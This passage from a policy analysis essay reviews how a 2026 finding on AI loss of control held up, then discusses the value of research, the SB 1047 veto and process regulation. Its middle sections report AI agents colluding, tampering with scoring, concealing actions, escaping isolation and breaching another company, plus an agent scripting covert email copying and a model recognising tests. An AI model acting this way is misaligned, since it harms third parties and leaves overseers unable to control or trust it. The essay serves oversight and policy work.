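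### The February 2026 finding on loss of control

The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control is a good test of how well a finding holds up over time, because it includes the reasons for its findings and much has happened since.

Bengio and colleagues restrict the term there to severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They exclude everyday cases of AI doing something its developer or user did not intend, as well as gradual cases in which people come to depend on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the outcome.

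The assessments name three conditions for an AI system to undermine human control. The system must have the ability to do so, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. A system with access to cloud computing, for instance, has more opportunity than a customer service chatbot because it might be able to set up copies of itself.

Experts disagree about the future risk of losing control of AI. Those who doubt it expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues were fairly definite about current AI systems, writing that they "do not pose immediate loss of control risks".

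A real loss of control would require an AI system to combine several abilities over a long period. Bengio and colleagues judged this to be beyond the systems of the time, mainly because AI agents could not work alone for long. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models had disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it, but only in laboratory settings, where they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

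They listed several gaps in the evidence. Researchers had done too little threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a harm could happen. They had few estimates of how AI models' abilities and tendencies might develop, and they could not say how likely a model must be to undermine control before safeguards should become mandatory. They also lacked the evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would grow into something more dangerous.

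These judgements were reasonable on the evidence available, and Bengio and colleagues warned that the relevant abilities were improving. But they did not give a date or event after which readers should stop relying on the finding. The report was published in February 2026, and by "current" it meant the models of 2025. A minister reading it that August could easily have thought it referred to the models available then.

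### What happened next

METR's figure of at least 16 hours was about eight times the 2025 figure in the OECD's scenarios. It means that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person two working days, not that it ran unattended for 16 hours. An attempt to regain control of an AI system might last weeks, and a system that failed half its tasks would have many chances to make a mistake in that time. Still, the claim that agents fail on longer tasks needed a higher threshold for what counts as "longer".

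In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the breach ended.

OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks and expected them to work separately. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when they reviewed the incident. Some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided the work and shared what they learned. Some tried to interfere with how OpenAI scored them, and others explored ways to conceal what they had done. They also reached the internet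 from an environment meant to prevent this, and many went on to Hugging Face to look for useful information.

According to METR's account, published in August, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the scoring worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the breach as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. OpenAI first treated it mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, meaning strategies that conflicted with what their developers intended. This change matters to risk assessors because better security can keep an agent in its test environment without changing what the agent tries to do there.

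There were other cases besides the breach. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that models had taken unsanctioned actions in its own tests. OpenAI disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, and another in November. In the November case, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist manipulation, but was not certain.

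### Which of the reasons still hold

OpenAI contained the July agents, and nothing suggests that regaining control was impossible or extremely costly. The breach therefore falls outside the definition that Bengio and colleagues used and does not disprove their finding, though it weakens some of their reasons for it.

| Reason given in February 2026 | Later evidence | How well the reason holds |
|---|---|---|
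| Agents fail on longer tasks | One model completes tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time | Much weaker, though weeks of reliable work remain unproven |
| Agents often cannot adapt to unexpected obstacles | The July agents found ways around several restrictions | Weaker, at least for cybersecurity tasks |
| Models undermine oversight only in laboratories, and usually fail or get caught | The agents reached another company's systems, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity days later | Much weaker |
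| Models cannot keep running when people try to stop them | OpenAI contained the agents | Largely intact |

The breach is less direct evidence against the main reason than it first appears. It lasted more than two days, but hundreds of agents took part, and a group can keep going even if each member works only briefly. The breach therefore does not show that a single agent could follow a plan for that long. Still, an assessor who asks only how long one agent can work may miss what many agents can do together.

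Bengio and colleagues had noted this possibility in a different chapter, under the reliability of AI agents. They recorded concerns that agents might collude or fail in the same way at once, and said that evidence was limited. The July breach supplied some of the missing evidence, but a reader who looked only at the gaps listed under loss of control would not have seen how relevant it was.

The setting was also unexpected, because Bengio and colleagues discussed opportunity mainly in terms of where people deploy AI systems, and the July agents were still being tested. According to OpenAI, the breach was driven mainly by a research model that it used only internally. Outside scientists cannot study such a model in the ordinary way, so a review of published research was poorly suited to warning of the breach.

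### Whether these events count as loss of control

Several people have used the phrase "loss of control" for the July breach. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Hindustan Times quoted him as saying that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Russell can be right without contradicting Bengio and colleagues, because they use the phrase differently.

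Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned about this confusion. They found that the International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A bill in the US Senate uses a broader definition that includes an AI system operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", as the July agents plainly did.

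Stix and colleagues proposed three levels of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. Based on public information, the July breach looks like a deviation, since no one has reported damage on a national scale. The levels describe only the outcome, so the label would be too mild if it led officials to ignore how the breach happened.

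Incident counts need the same care. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government funding, recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. The count includes AI systems that lied to users or ignored instructions, so most of the incidents may be far milder than anything in the February chapter. Reports can also rise because more people use AI agents or because a famous incident prompts people to report others. Without knowing how often people used the agents, an assessor can't tell whether a typical agent became harder to control in July.

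Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reject talk of "rogue" agents altogether in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that it misdescribes how such systems work and draws attention away from the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made. They worry that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour will end up making the company's defence for it.

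That objection is reasonable, since OpenAI set some impossible tasks and failed to keep the agents isolated. But an assessor can accept both explanations. The agents exploited the weak isolation in a way their developers did not intend, and better isolation would have stopped them. The finding about current AI systems has to cover both the agents' behavior and the isolation, because a tendency that is harmless in a secure laboratory may be dangerous in a badly run one.

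### Official revisions since the breach

The UN panel responded first, releasing an advance, unedited version of its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, ten weeks after the breach. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct ...". This definition is broader than the February report's because it does not require that control be costly or impossible to regain.

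Bengio, as the panel's co-chair, said in the release that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These resemble the three conditions in the February chapter, but the capability condition is easier to meet. An AI system now had to be capable only of pursuing its goal, rather than of undermining human control, and cheating on a test takes much less ability than defeating every attempt to shut the system down.

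The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. It thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as finding failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". The panel was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. Better planning ability could make this problem worse, because such an agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

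The UN panel's brief is the closest thing to an official revision of the February finding, but the panel cannot amend another body's report. Bengio's own statements cannot amend it either, because the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published on 9 September, he called recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. Two weeks later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI companies had offered "no convincing technical solutions". Any Key Update the report's team has published since the breach has attracted little notice.

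Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports the institute's central judgement that, if nothing changes, AI may improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. The institute said it believed this but remained "highly uncertain". It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable AI systems.

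This judgement about where AI is heading is compatible with the February finding about what AI could do at the time. The institute's argument rests largely on companies using AI to build their next models. According to Inc. Russia, the letter cites Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes could carry over into later models.

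The institute acknowledged that it did not know when or how much progress would speed up, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow it. Many of its figures also came from developers. It pointed out that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Officials who test models only after public release will learn about their abilities late, even if they publish assessments often.

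Difficulty detecting incidents also delays revisions. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Assessors can revise a finding in response to an incident only if someone has noticed and disclosed it.

Bengio and colleagues could have made their finding easier to use by stating when the reasons for it would no longer hold. They could have written, for example, that models available before December 2025 posed no immediate risk, and that readers should stop relying on this judgement once agents could complete two-day tasks half the time or had evaded oversight outside a laboratory. Both had happened by the end of July, so a minister would have known that the finding was due for review without waiting for another edition. Such conditions are easier to choose in hindsight,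 and because Bengio and colleagues had treated cooperation between agents as a reliability issue, they might well have left it out.

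## When a call for more research is adequate

Officials who know that a finding is out of date may still have to decide before better evidence arrives. They can act now, or commission a study and wait for its results. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A study has no value of this kind if none of its possible results would change what officials do, however good the science is.

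### A worked case

Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of being real, and would cause £200 billion of damage if it is real and nobody acts. A protective measure costs £10 billion and prevents all of the damage. Acting now is better than never acting, which would cost £20 billion on average (0.1 × £200 billion).

Now suppose a study would always establish in time whether the hazard is real. Officials would then pay for the measure only in the one case in ten where they need it, and the expected cost would fall to 0.1 × 10, or 1. That is 9 less than the cost of acting now, so officials should be willing to pay up to 9 for the study.

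If a real hazard has probability *q* of striking before the research is finished, it costs 200 with probability *q* and 10 otherwise. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.1 × [200 × *q* + 10 × (1 − *q*)] = 1 + 19 × *q*. Waiting has a lower expected cost than acting now only if *q* is below 9/19, or about 0.47.

Researchers can also be wrong. If they miss a real hazard one time in five, the expected cost of waiting becomes 4.8 + 15.2 × *q*, and the limit on *q* falls to about 0.34. If they also raise a false alarm in one of every five harmless cases, officials will sometimes pay for a measure they don't need, and the limit falls to about 0.22.

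These limits can be turned into deadlines. If a real hazard had a 20% chance of striking each year, officials could wait almost three years for a perfect study, but less than two years for a study that missed real hazards one time in five. They might have less time with AI, because the yearly chance could rise as models improve.

Some studies are not worth waiting for because officials should act whatever the result. In this example, that is true of any study that would miss more than 47% of real hazards. The 2025 biology trial had a 64% chance of missing a near doubling in the number of novices who completed the core tasks. If such an increase were the hazard and the costs were those in this example, the trial's result would not have justified delaying the measure.

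Experts often disagree most about the chance that the hazard is real. The table varies only that number.

| Chance the hazard is real | Better choice without a study | Value of a perfect answer in time | Limit on *q* with a perfect study | Limit on *q* if researchers miss one real hazard in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do not act | 1.9 | None | None |
| 5% | Either | 9.5 | None | None |
| 10% | Act | 9 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
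| 20% | Act | 8 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 50% | Act | 5 | 0.05 | Never worth waiting |

A study is most valuable when the chance of the hazard is 5%, where acting and not acting have the same expected loss. At 1%, officials would not act on the present evidence anyway, so waiting for a study cannot leave them worse off. At 20%, waiting for an imperfect study makes sense only if the hazard will almost certainly not occur before the study is finished. When a risk is deeply uncertain, one official may put the chance at 1% and another at 20%, and they will disagree about whether to wait even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

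### Protection during the wait

Officials can often take a smaller measure while researchers work. Suppose a temporary safeguard costs 1 and halves the chance that a real hazard strikes before the research is finished. Waiting with the safeguard then costs 2 + 9.5 × *q*. This is less than the cost of acting now when *q* is below about 0.84, and less than the cost of waiting without the safeguard when *q* is above about 0.11.

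Officials can also take the full measure now and reverse it later. If they could recover half of its cost after learning that the hazard was harmless, acting now while studying the hazard would cost 5.5 on average (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5). Waiting unprotected would then be better only if *q* was below about 0.24. The filters that AI companies added in 2025 are roughly reversible in this way, although loosening a filter doesn't recover the work it has already blocked.

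These figures leave out the price of the study, which officials would have to add to every option that includes one.

### A test for research recommendations

The worked case suggests five things to look for when an assessment offers research as a reason to wait:

- **The decision that the answer would change.** Without one, the study has no value of information.
- **Who will do the work and who will pay.** If nobody does the study, waiting for it costs 20, the same as never acting.
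- **A deadline.** The longer the study takes, the likelier it is that a real hazard will strike first.
- **What will happen in the meantime.** A temporary safeguard can make a long study affordable.
- **The result that would trigger action.** The expected cost of 1 assumes that officials act as soon as researchers confirm the hazard. If they spend two years arguing over what counts as confirmation, they lose the benefit of an early answer.

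Plenty of worthwhile research would fail this test. A mathematician studying how neural networks learn may have no government decision in mind, which is fine unless someone is delaying a safeguard until she finishes.

Four assessments show how adequate official and semi-official calls for research are. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on loss of control lists evidence gaps, followed by "challenges for policymakers". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents priorities from a meeting the Singapore government organised in May 2026. Willis and colleagues find the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and end with recommendations to governments. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examines whether AI tools trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

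| Research item | Decision | Who does it and who pays | Deadline | Meanwhile | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, evidence gap: "a lack of detailed threat modelling" | Partly: when to make safeguards mandatory | No | No | No | No; the missing threshold is itself a gap |
| Bengio and colleagues, challenge for policymakers: possible rules on "access and permissions" | Yes | No | No | Partly: a warning that preparation may have to start early | No |
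| Casper and Mindermann: "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" | Partly: where to draw the lines | No | No | Partly: continuous monitoring of models with strong hacking skills | Requested but not supplied |
| Willis and colleagues: a "federally funded research agenda" | No | The US government pays; no lead agency | No | Yes: scenario planning and exercises | Only "adequate evidence", which has no definition |
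| National Academies: an "if-then" strategy | Partly: what to assess next | Two named agencies; no budget | No | Yes: continuous evaluation | Yes, though the examples lead mostly to more assessment |
| National Academies: "more research" on screening DNA orders | Partly: how to make screening an effective checkpoint | No | No | No | No |

Some of the blanks reflect the authors' mandates. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and Casper and Mindermann describe the consensus as "not a policy document". The other two groups had more freedom. For example, an executive order directed the National Academies to recommend ways to reduce the biosecurity risks from AI. If a mandate kept authors from naming a budget or a trigger, some other body would have to supply it before their research could justify a delay.

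### Which decision the research would inform

Bengio and colleagues end their chapter on loss of control in a regular format, listing what has changed since the last edition, the evidence gaps, the possible mitigations and the challenges for policymakers. Readers can easily find what scientists do not know and, a page later, which decisions governments face.

The decisions include how to support better testing and whether to limit what AI systems may do in particular settings. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI system's access, such as an internet connection or a cloud computing account, from its permissions, such as the authority to run code or make payments. They also consider how critical the surrounding system is, since a mistake by an AI agent could do far more harm in a power grid than in a shop's customer service.

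However, they do not explain how the gaps affect the decisions. If threat models showed, for example, that most ways an AI system could escape human control involved renting servers, officials could first restrict its permission to rent them and leave other permissions alone. Explaining that link would show a minister why the modelling was worth paying for.

Willis and colleagues connect research to policy choices less clearly. Their research agenda covers all six hazards they assessed, from supervolcanoes to AI, and ranges from physical processes to how people perceive risk. Elsewhere they list options for AI, such as keeping the ability to roll back a system that causes harm, or pausing AI development until safety protocols are in place. But they don't say what research finding would favour a pause over a lesser measure.

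### Who does the work and who pays

The National Academies are the most specific about who should do what, so a member of Congress at least knows which agencies to question if nothing happens. They ask parts of the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense to fund AI tools for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. They assign the if-then strategy to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called.

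Willis and colleagues want the federal government to fund research and coordinate the funding across agencies, but they do not put any agency in charge. They would start by bringing together people from many disciplines and sectors to help decide what to study.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore document, including staff from AI companies and government safety institutes, who would be well placed to do much of the research. But they took part as individuals, so their agreement that a question is important does not commit their employers to answering it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, said that the evidence gaps "must be addressed alongside innovation" but did not say who should address them.

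None of the four assessments gives a funding figure for the research it recommends. Casper and Mindermann write that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace work on safety, and that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. They give no total for safety research, so readers cannot tell how large the gap is or how much more governments would need to spend. The National Academies name the National Academy of Sciences, the Department of Defense and the Army Research Office as funders of their study, but that money paid for the assessment, not the research it recommends.

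A budget would also help officials judge whether a study is worth doing. In the worked case, perfect information was worth 9, so a study costing 12 would not be worth funding even if it answered the question. If an assessor lists 30 gaps without costs, officials cannot make this comparison and may overlook the cheapest useful study.

### Deadlines and the meantime

None of the four sets a date by which researchers should answer a question. Casper and Mindermann come closest, writing that better tests of dangerous capabilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months". They also think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. These statements convey urgency, but research that took until 2030 would not miss any stated deadline.

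*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a section on loss-of-control risk assessment, and so does the 2026 edition. Researchers have made some progress. The newer edition cites experiments on skills that could contribute to a loss of control, such as copying software to other machines and resisting shutdown. Even so, Casper and Mindermann call the field "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Without a deadline or an intermediate goal, it is hard to tell whether a third section on the topic would be disappointing or roughly what to expect.

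Some questions cannot have an ordinary deadline because their answers depend on AI systems that do not exist yet. For these, officials could set a date for reviewing the decision instead.

Willis and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain however much research governments fund. For AI, they recommend testing plans against many plausible scenarios and running exercises with policymakers. This work is useful while governments wait for research results, since an exercise might reveal that nobody has the authority to order a shutdown. But it would do little to make a catastrophe less likely, and a realistic exercise is hard to design when the possible outcomes are so poorly defined.

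The National Academies give the clearest example of a missing interim measure. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and the National Academies regard this as an important checkpoint because a design on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it. But they found that existing AI tools could design toxins that might evade screening, though they expected any harm from such toxins to be local, not on the scale of a pandemic. They concluded that more research was needed to make screening an efficient control point, but named no agency to do it and no temporary protection in the meantime.

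Existing law may not fill this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, beyond a programme that covers certain agents and toxins. Oversight otherwise depends on other laws, federal guidance and self-governance. The White House released a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026, but its title suggests that it is about stopping dangerous research, which is a different task from deciding how good an AI design tool must be before DNA companies need stronger checks.

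### Results that would trigger action

The if-then strategy is the most developed trigger in any of the four assessments. It starts with the data used to train AI systems. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment. A tool for designing viruses would also need suitable data, so the National Academies treat a new dataset as an early sign that a new capability may follow.

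For example, if scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, officials should test whether AI models can predict or design that severity. If developers build a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk of bioweapons. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), which announced the findings in March 2025, reported that the National Academies knew of no tool that could design a virus from scratch and no dataset that could train one. The triggers were meant to help officials decide when to revisit that judgement. The February 2026 finding on loss of control had no such triggers.

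The National Academies say that crossing a threshold should activate both risk assessment and mitigation, but in their examples, officials respond only by evaluating, watching or assessing. None of the examples includes a protective measure, such as restricting access to a dataset or delaying the release of a model. This is a weakness because a government could follow every example and still respond to the most serious warning by starting another study.

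The National Academies also want agencies to create more biological datasets suitable for AI and make them public. That would help vaccine developers, but some of the data could trigger a warning under the if-then strategy. They suggest that a risk-benefit assessment may be useful for research into dangerous agents, but they would still have to say which datasets agencies should withhold, and on what evidence.

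In a summary for policymakers, Casper and Mindermann make it a priority to define "red lines" and refer readers to the section on loss-of-control risk assessment. That section describes warning signs but doesn't specify what an AI agent would have to do before a government stepped in. It mentions agents that have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and fears that some systems could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

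Bengio and colleagues point out that even if experts agreed on when safeguards should become mandatory, a model might cross that line without failing any single test, because two abilities that are harmless separately could be dangerous together. For now, some triggers for safeguards come from AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Twelve companies published or updated these frameworks in 2025. The frameworks are mostly voluntary, and each company usually sets its own triggers.

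A trigger also depends on tests that can detect the danger. Casper and Mindermann recount that Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not reliably show whether the model behaved as Anthropic intended. In the worked case, missed dangers shorten the time that officials can safely wait. This makes research on testing methods unusually valuable, because a better method reduces errors in every later study that uses it.

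### What a complete recommendation would look like

A recommendation on loss of control could include all five elements in one paragraph. Suppose the British government announced this plan. By June 2027, the AI Security Institute will measure how often leading AI agents can rent a server, pass the identity checks and keep a copy of themselves running for a week. The science department will pay. The government will use the result to decide whether developers may let agents open cloud accounts without a person's approval. Until then, agents will need approval. If any agent succeeds in more than one attempt in 20, the approval requirement will stay. If none succeeds in 100 attempts, it will lapse until the next generation of models.

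The numbers are invented, and experts would argue about them. If an agent failed 100 independent attempts, its true success rate would probably be below 3%, but an agent that recognised the test could fail on purpose. The government would also need the legal power to impose the rule. The plan has no rule for results between the two limits, and would need one before the tests began. It also covers only one route to losing control. An agent that broke into a company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, would not need to rent any.

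Still, people could criticise the plan usefully. A cloud company could object that the approval rule would cost its customers too much. A scientist might argue that a success rate of one in 20 is far too high when a company runs thousands of agents at once. Neither would have anything to dispute if the plan said only that "more research is needed on autonomous replication".

### When research is not the obstacle

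Sometimes researchers already know how to reduce a risk. Casper and Mindermann write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. They think a lack of scientific progress is not necessarily the main bottleneck in managing AI risks. For sexual abuse images of children, they describe the science as comparatively mature and say the main constraints are the lack of common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove.

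In such cases, another study of whether the danger is real has almost no value of information, because officials should make the same decision whatever it finds. The UN panel's view that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity before the July breach suggests that this is also true of part of the loss-of-control problem. A company can know that it should isolate its test systems properly without a new theory of AI behaviour. It is still worth studying whether the agents would try something similar from a well-secured system, but a company can fix its network before researchers answer that question.

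Some protective measures also produce evidence. Casper and Mindermann ask governments to require more transparency and set up reporting systems, because outside scientists cannot study incidents that companies do not disclose. *Converging Risks*, which the Federation of American Scientists, a private group, wrote after a series of meetings with the Future of Life Institute, similarly recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and would work in several possible futures. If AI companies had to report every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment, officials could respond sooner to the next one, and researchers could use the reports to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

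## Whether waiting for evidence is a neutral choice

While officials wait for research, companies keep releasing AI models under existing rules. Waiting therefore has effects of its own, even if it can look neutral. How much evidence a government needs before it regulates became a pressing question in 2024, when a bill on catastrophic AI risks reached the governor of California.

### The California bill

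The bill, SB 1047, was meant to prevent disasters such as mass deaths from a weapon or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that it applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if one of those models caused harm.

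The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported SB 1047, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noting that it did not require a licence. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice and its allies, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Nobody had, but a government that required a real example before acting could not pass a law against AI catastrophes until after the first one.

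Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a stronger objection in an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. She also argued that the science was too immature for developers to comply, because the bill relied on federal guidance that did not exist and there was no standard test for whether a system could cause the harms the bill covered. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections but asked the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration". She did not say who would do the study, when it would be due, or what result would change her mind.

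### The case for a high standard

On 24 September 2024, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, 17 academics argued more generally that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*). They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.

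They proposed four milestones. Researchers would classify the ways AI could cause harm, measure the marginal risk of each, classify the policies that might help, and then write a blueprint that matched policies to conditions, such as a model gaining a particular ability. The blueprint is the most useful of the four, because people who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears.

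Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the milestones are easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. For example, a large public catalogue of AI risks already existed when the paper came out, and arguably met the first milestone. They worry that opponents could use such open-ended goals to delay regulation.

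The 2024 paper also left its two main terms undefined, and the definitions matter. In the worked case above, spending £10 billion to prevent £200 billion of damage made sense if the hazard had more than a 5% chance of being real. A government that acted only if the chance was above 50% would refuse to spend the £10 billion even at 40%, when doing nothing would cost £80 billion on average. But if the measure cost £150 billion, the break-even chance would be 75%, and a high standard would make sense. The right standard depends on what the measure costs and whether officials can reverse it.

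### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill five days after the paper came out. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's main complaint was that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, so it could miss a small but dangerous model and give the public a false sense of security. It would also have applied strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model. Better evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe would not have answered this complaint, though a better way of choosing the models might have. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's own call for safety protocols, since the bill mainly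 required developers to write, publish and follow them.

### Why the existing evidence may be skewed

Casper and colleagues place Newsom, Lofgren and the 17 academics in a broad coalition for evidence-based AI policy, though they caution that its members often disagree. While Casper and colleagues do not object to using evidence, they argue that the evidence available now is biased, and that a government that sets too high a standard of evidence may never collect enough to meet it.

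One bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other developers could not learn from the episode. Similarly, outside scientists had no access to the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 before the breach happened.

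The available evidence also depends on what is easy to measure. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly hateful statements about a group, but subtler prejudice is harder to detect and can remain after developers have trained the model not to make such statements. Harm that has never happened is even harder to measure. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would have a 39% chance of completing nine flights safely, so those successes were weak evidence of safety.

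Casper and colleagues also point to the industry's role in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. They add that five of the 17 academics had company ties that their paper did not disclose, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. A note added to the paper in October 2024 said that some authors had other affiliations but did not name them. The paper should have disclosed these ties, but they do not show that its argument was wrong. It also favoured transparency rules, which the same companies would have had to follow.

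These biases would mostly make AI look safer than it is, but some pressures have the opposite effect. A team that gets a model to deceive its testers has a more publishable result than a team that tries and fails, and a company may like the publicity from calling its product dangerously powerful. If the evidence is skewed, officials should put less trust in a lack of reported harm, but they still cannot tell from this how large the danger is.

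### Process rules and substantive limits

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces evidence.

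They list 15 goals for governments. The first is to set up an institute that studies risks and tests AI systems. Nine more would make developers document their work. Developers would register their most capable models, describe each model's intended uses, assess its risks, have an outsider assess them too, and explain how they plan to reduce them. They would also monitor models after release and document their security, computing power and any procedures for shutting a model down. The other five would make these documents available to the public and regulators, let courts compare one developer's documents with another's, label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious incidents.

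Casper and colleagues then checked which goals seven governments had met by February 2025. The table counts their results.

| Government | Goals met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| China | 3 | 7, one of them only proposed | 5 |
| Brazil | 3, all only proposed | 3, all only proposed | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2, both only proposed | 12 |
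| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and has tested dozens of models, but it met only one goal, having an institute. No government let courts compare developers' documents. The scores describe rules as written, and governments have since changed several of them. The scores also weight every goal equally, although labelling AI-generated images would do much less to prevent a catastrophe than reporting an escaped agent.

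The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The 17 academics applied their high standard only to highly committal policy, and favoured transparency requirements, incident reporting and possibly a register of capable models. SB 1047 was hard to place because it combined both kinds of regulation. Its safety plans and whistleblower protections were process rules, while liability for harm and the power to switch off a model were more committal. Lofgren objected most to the last two, arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time.

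### Whether process rules are cheap and easy to undo

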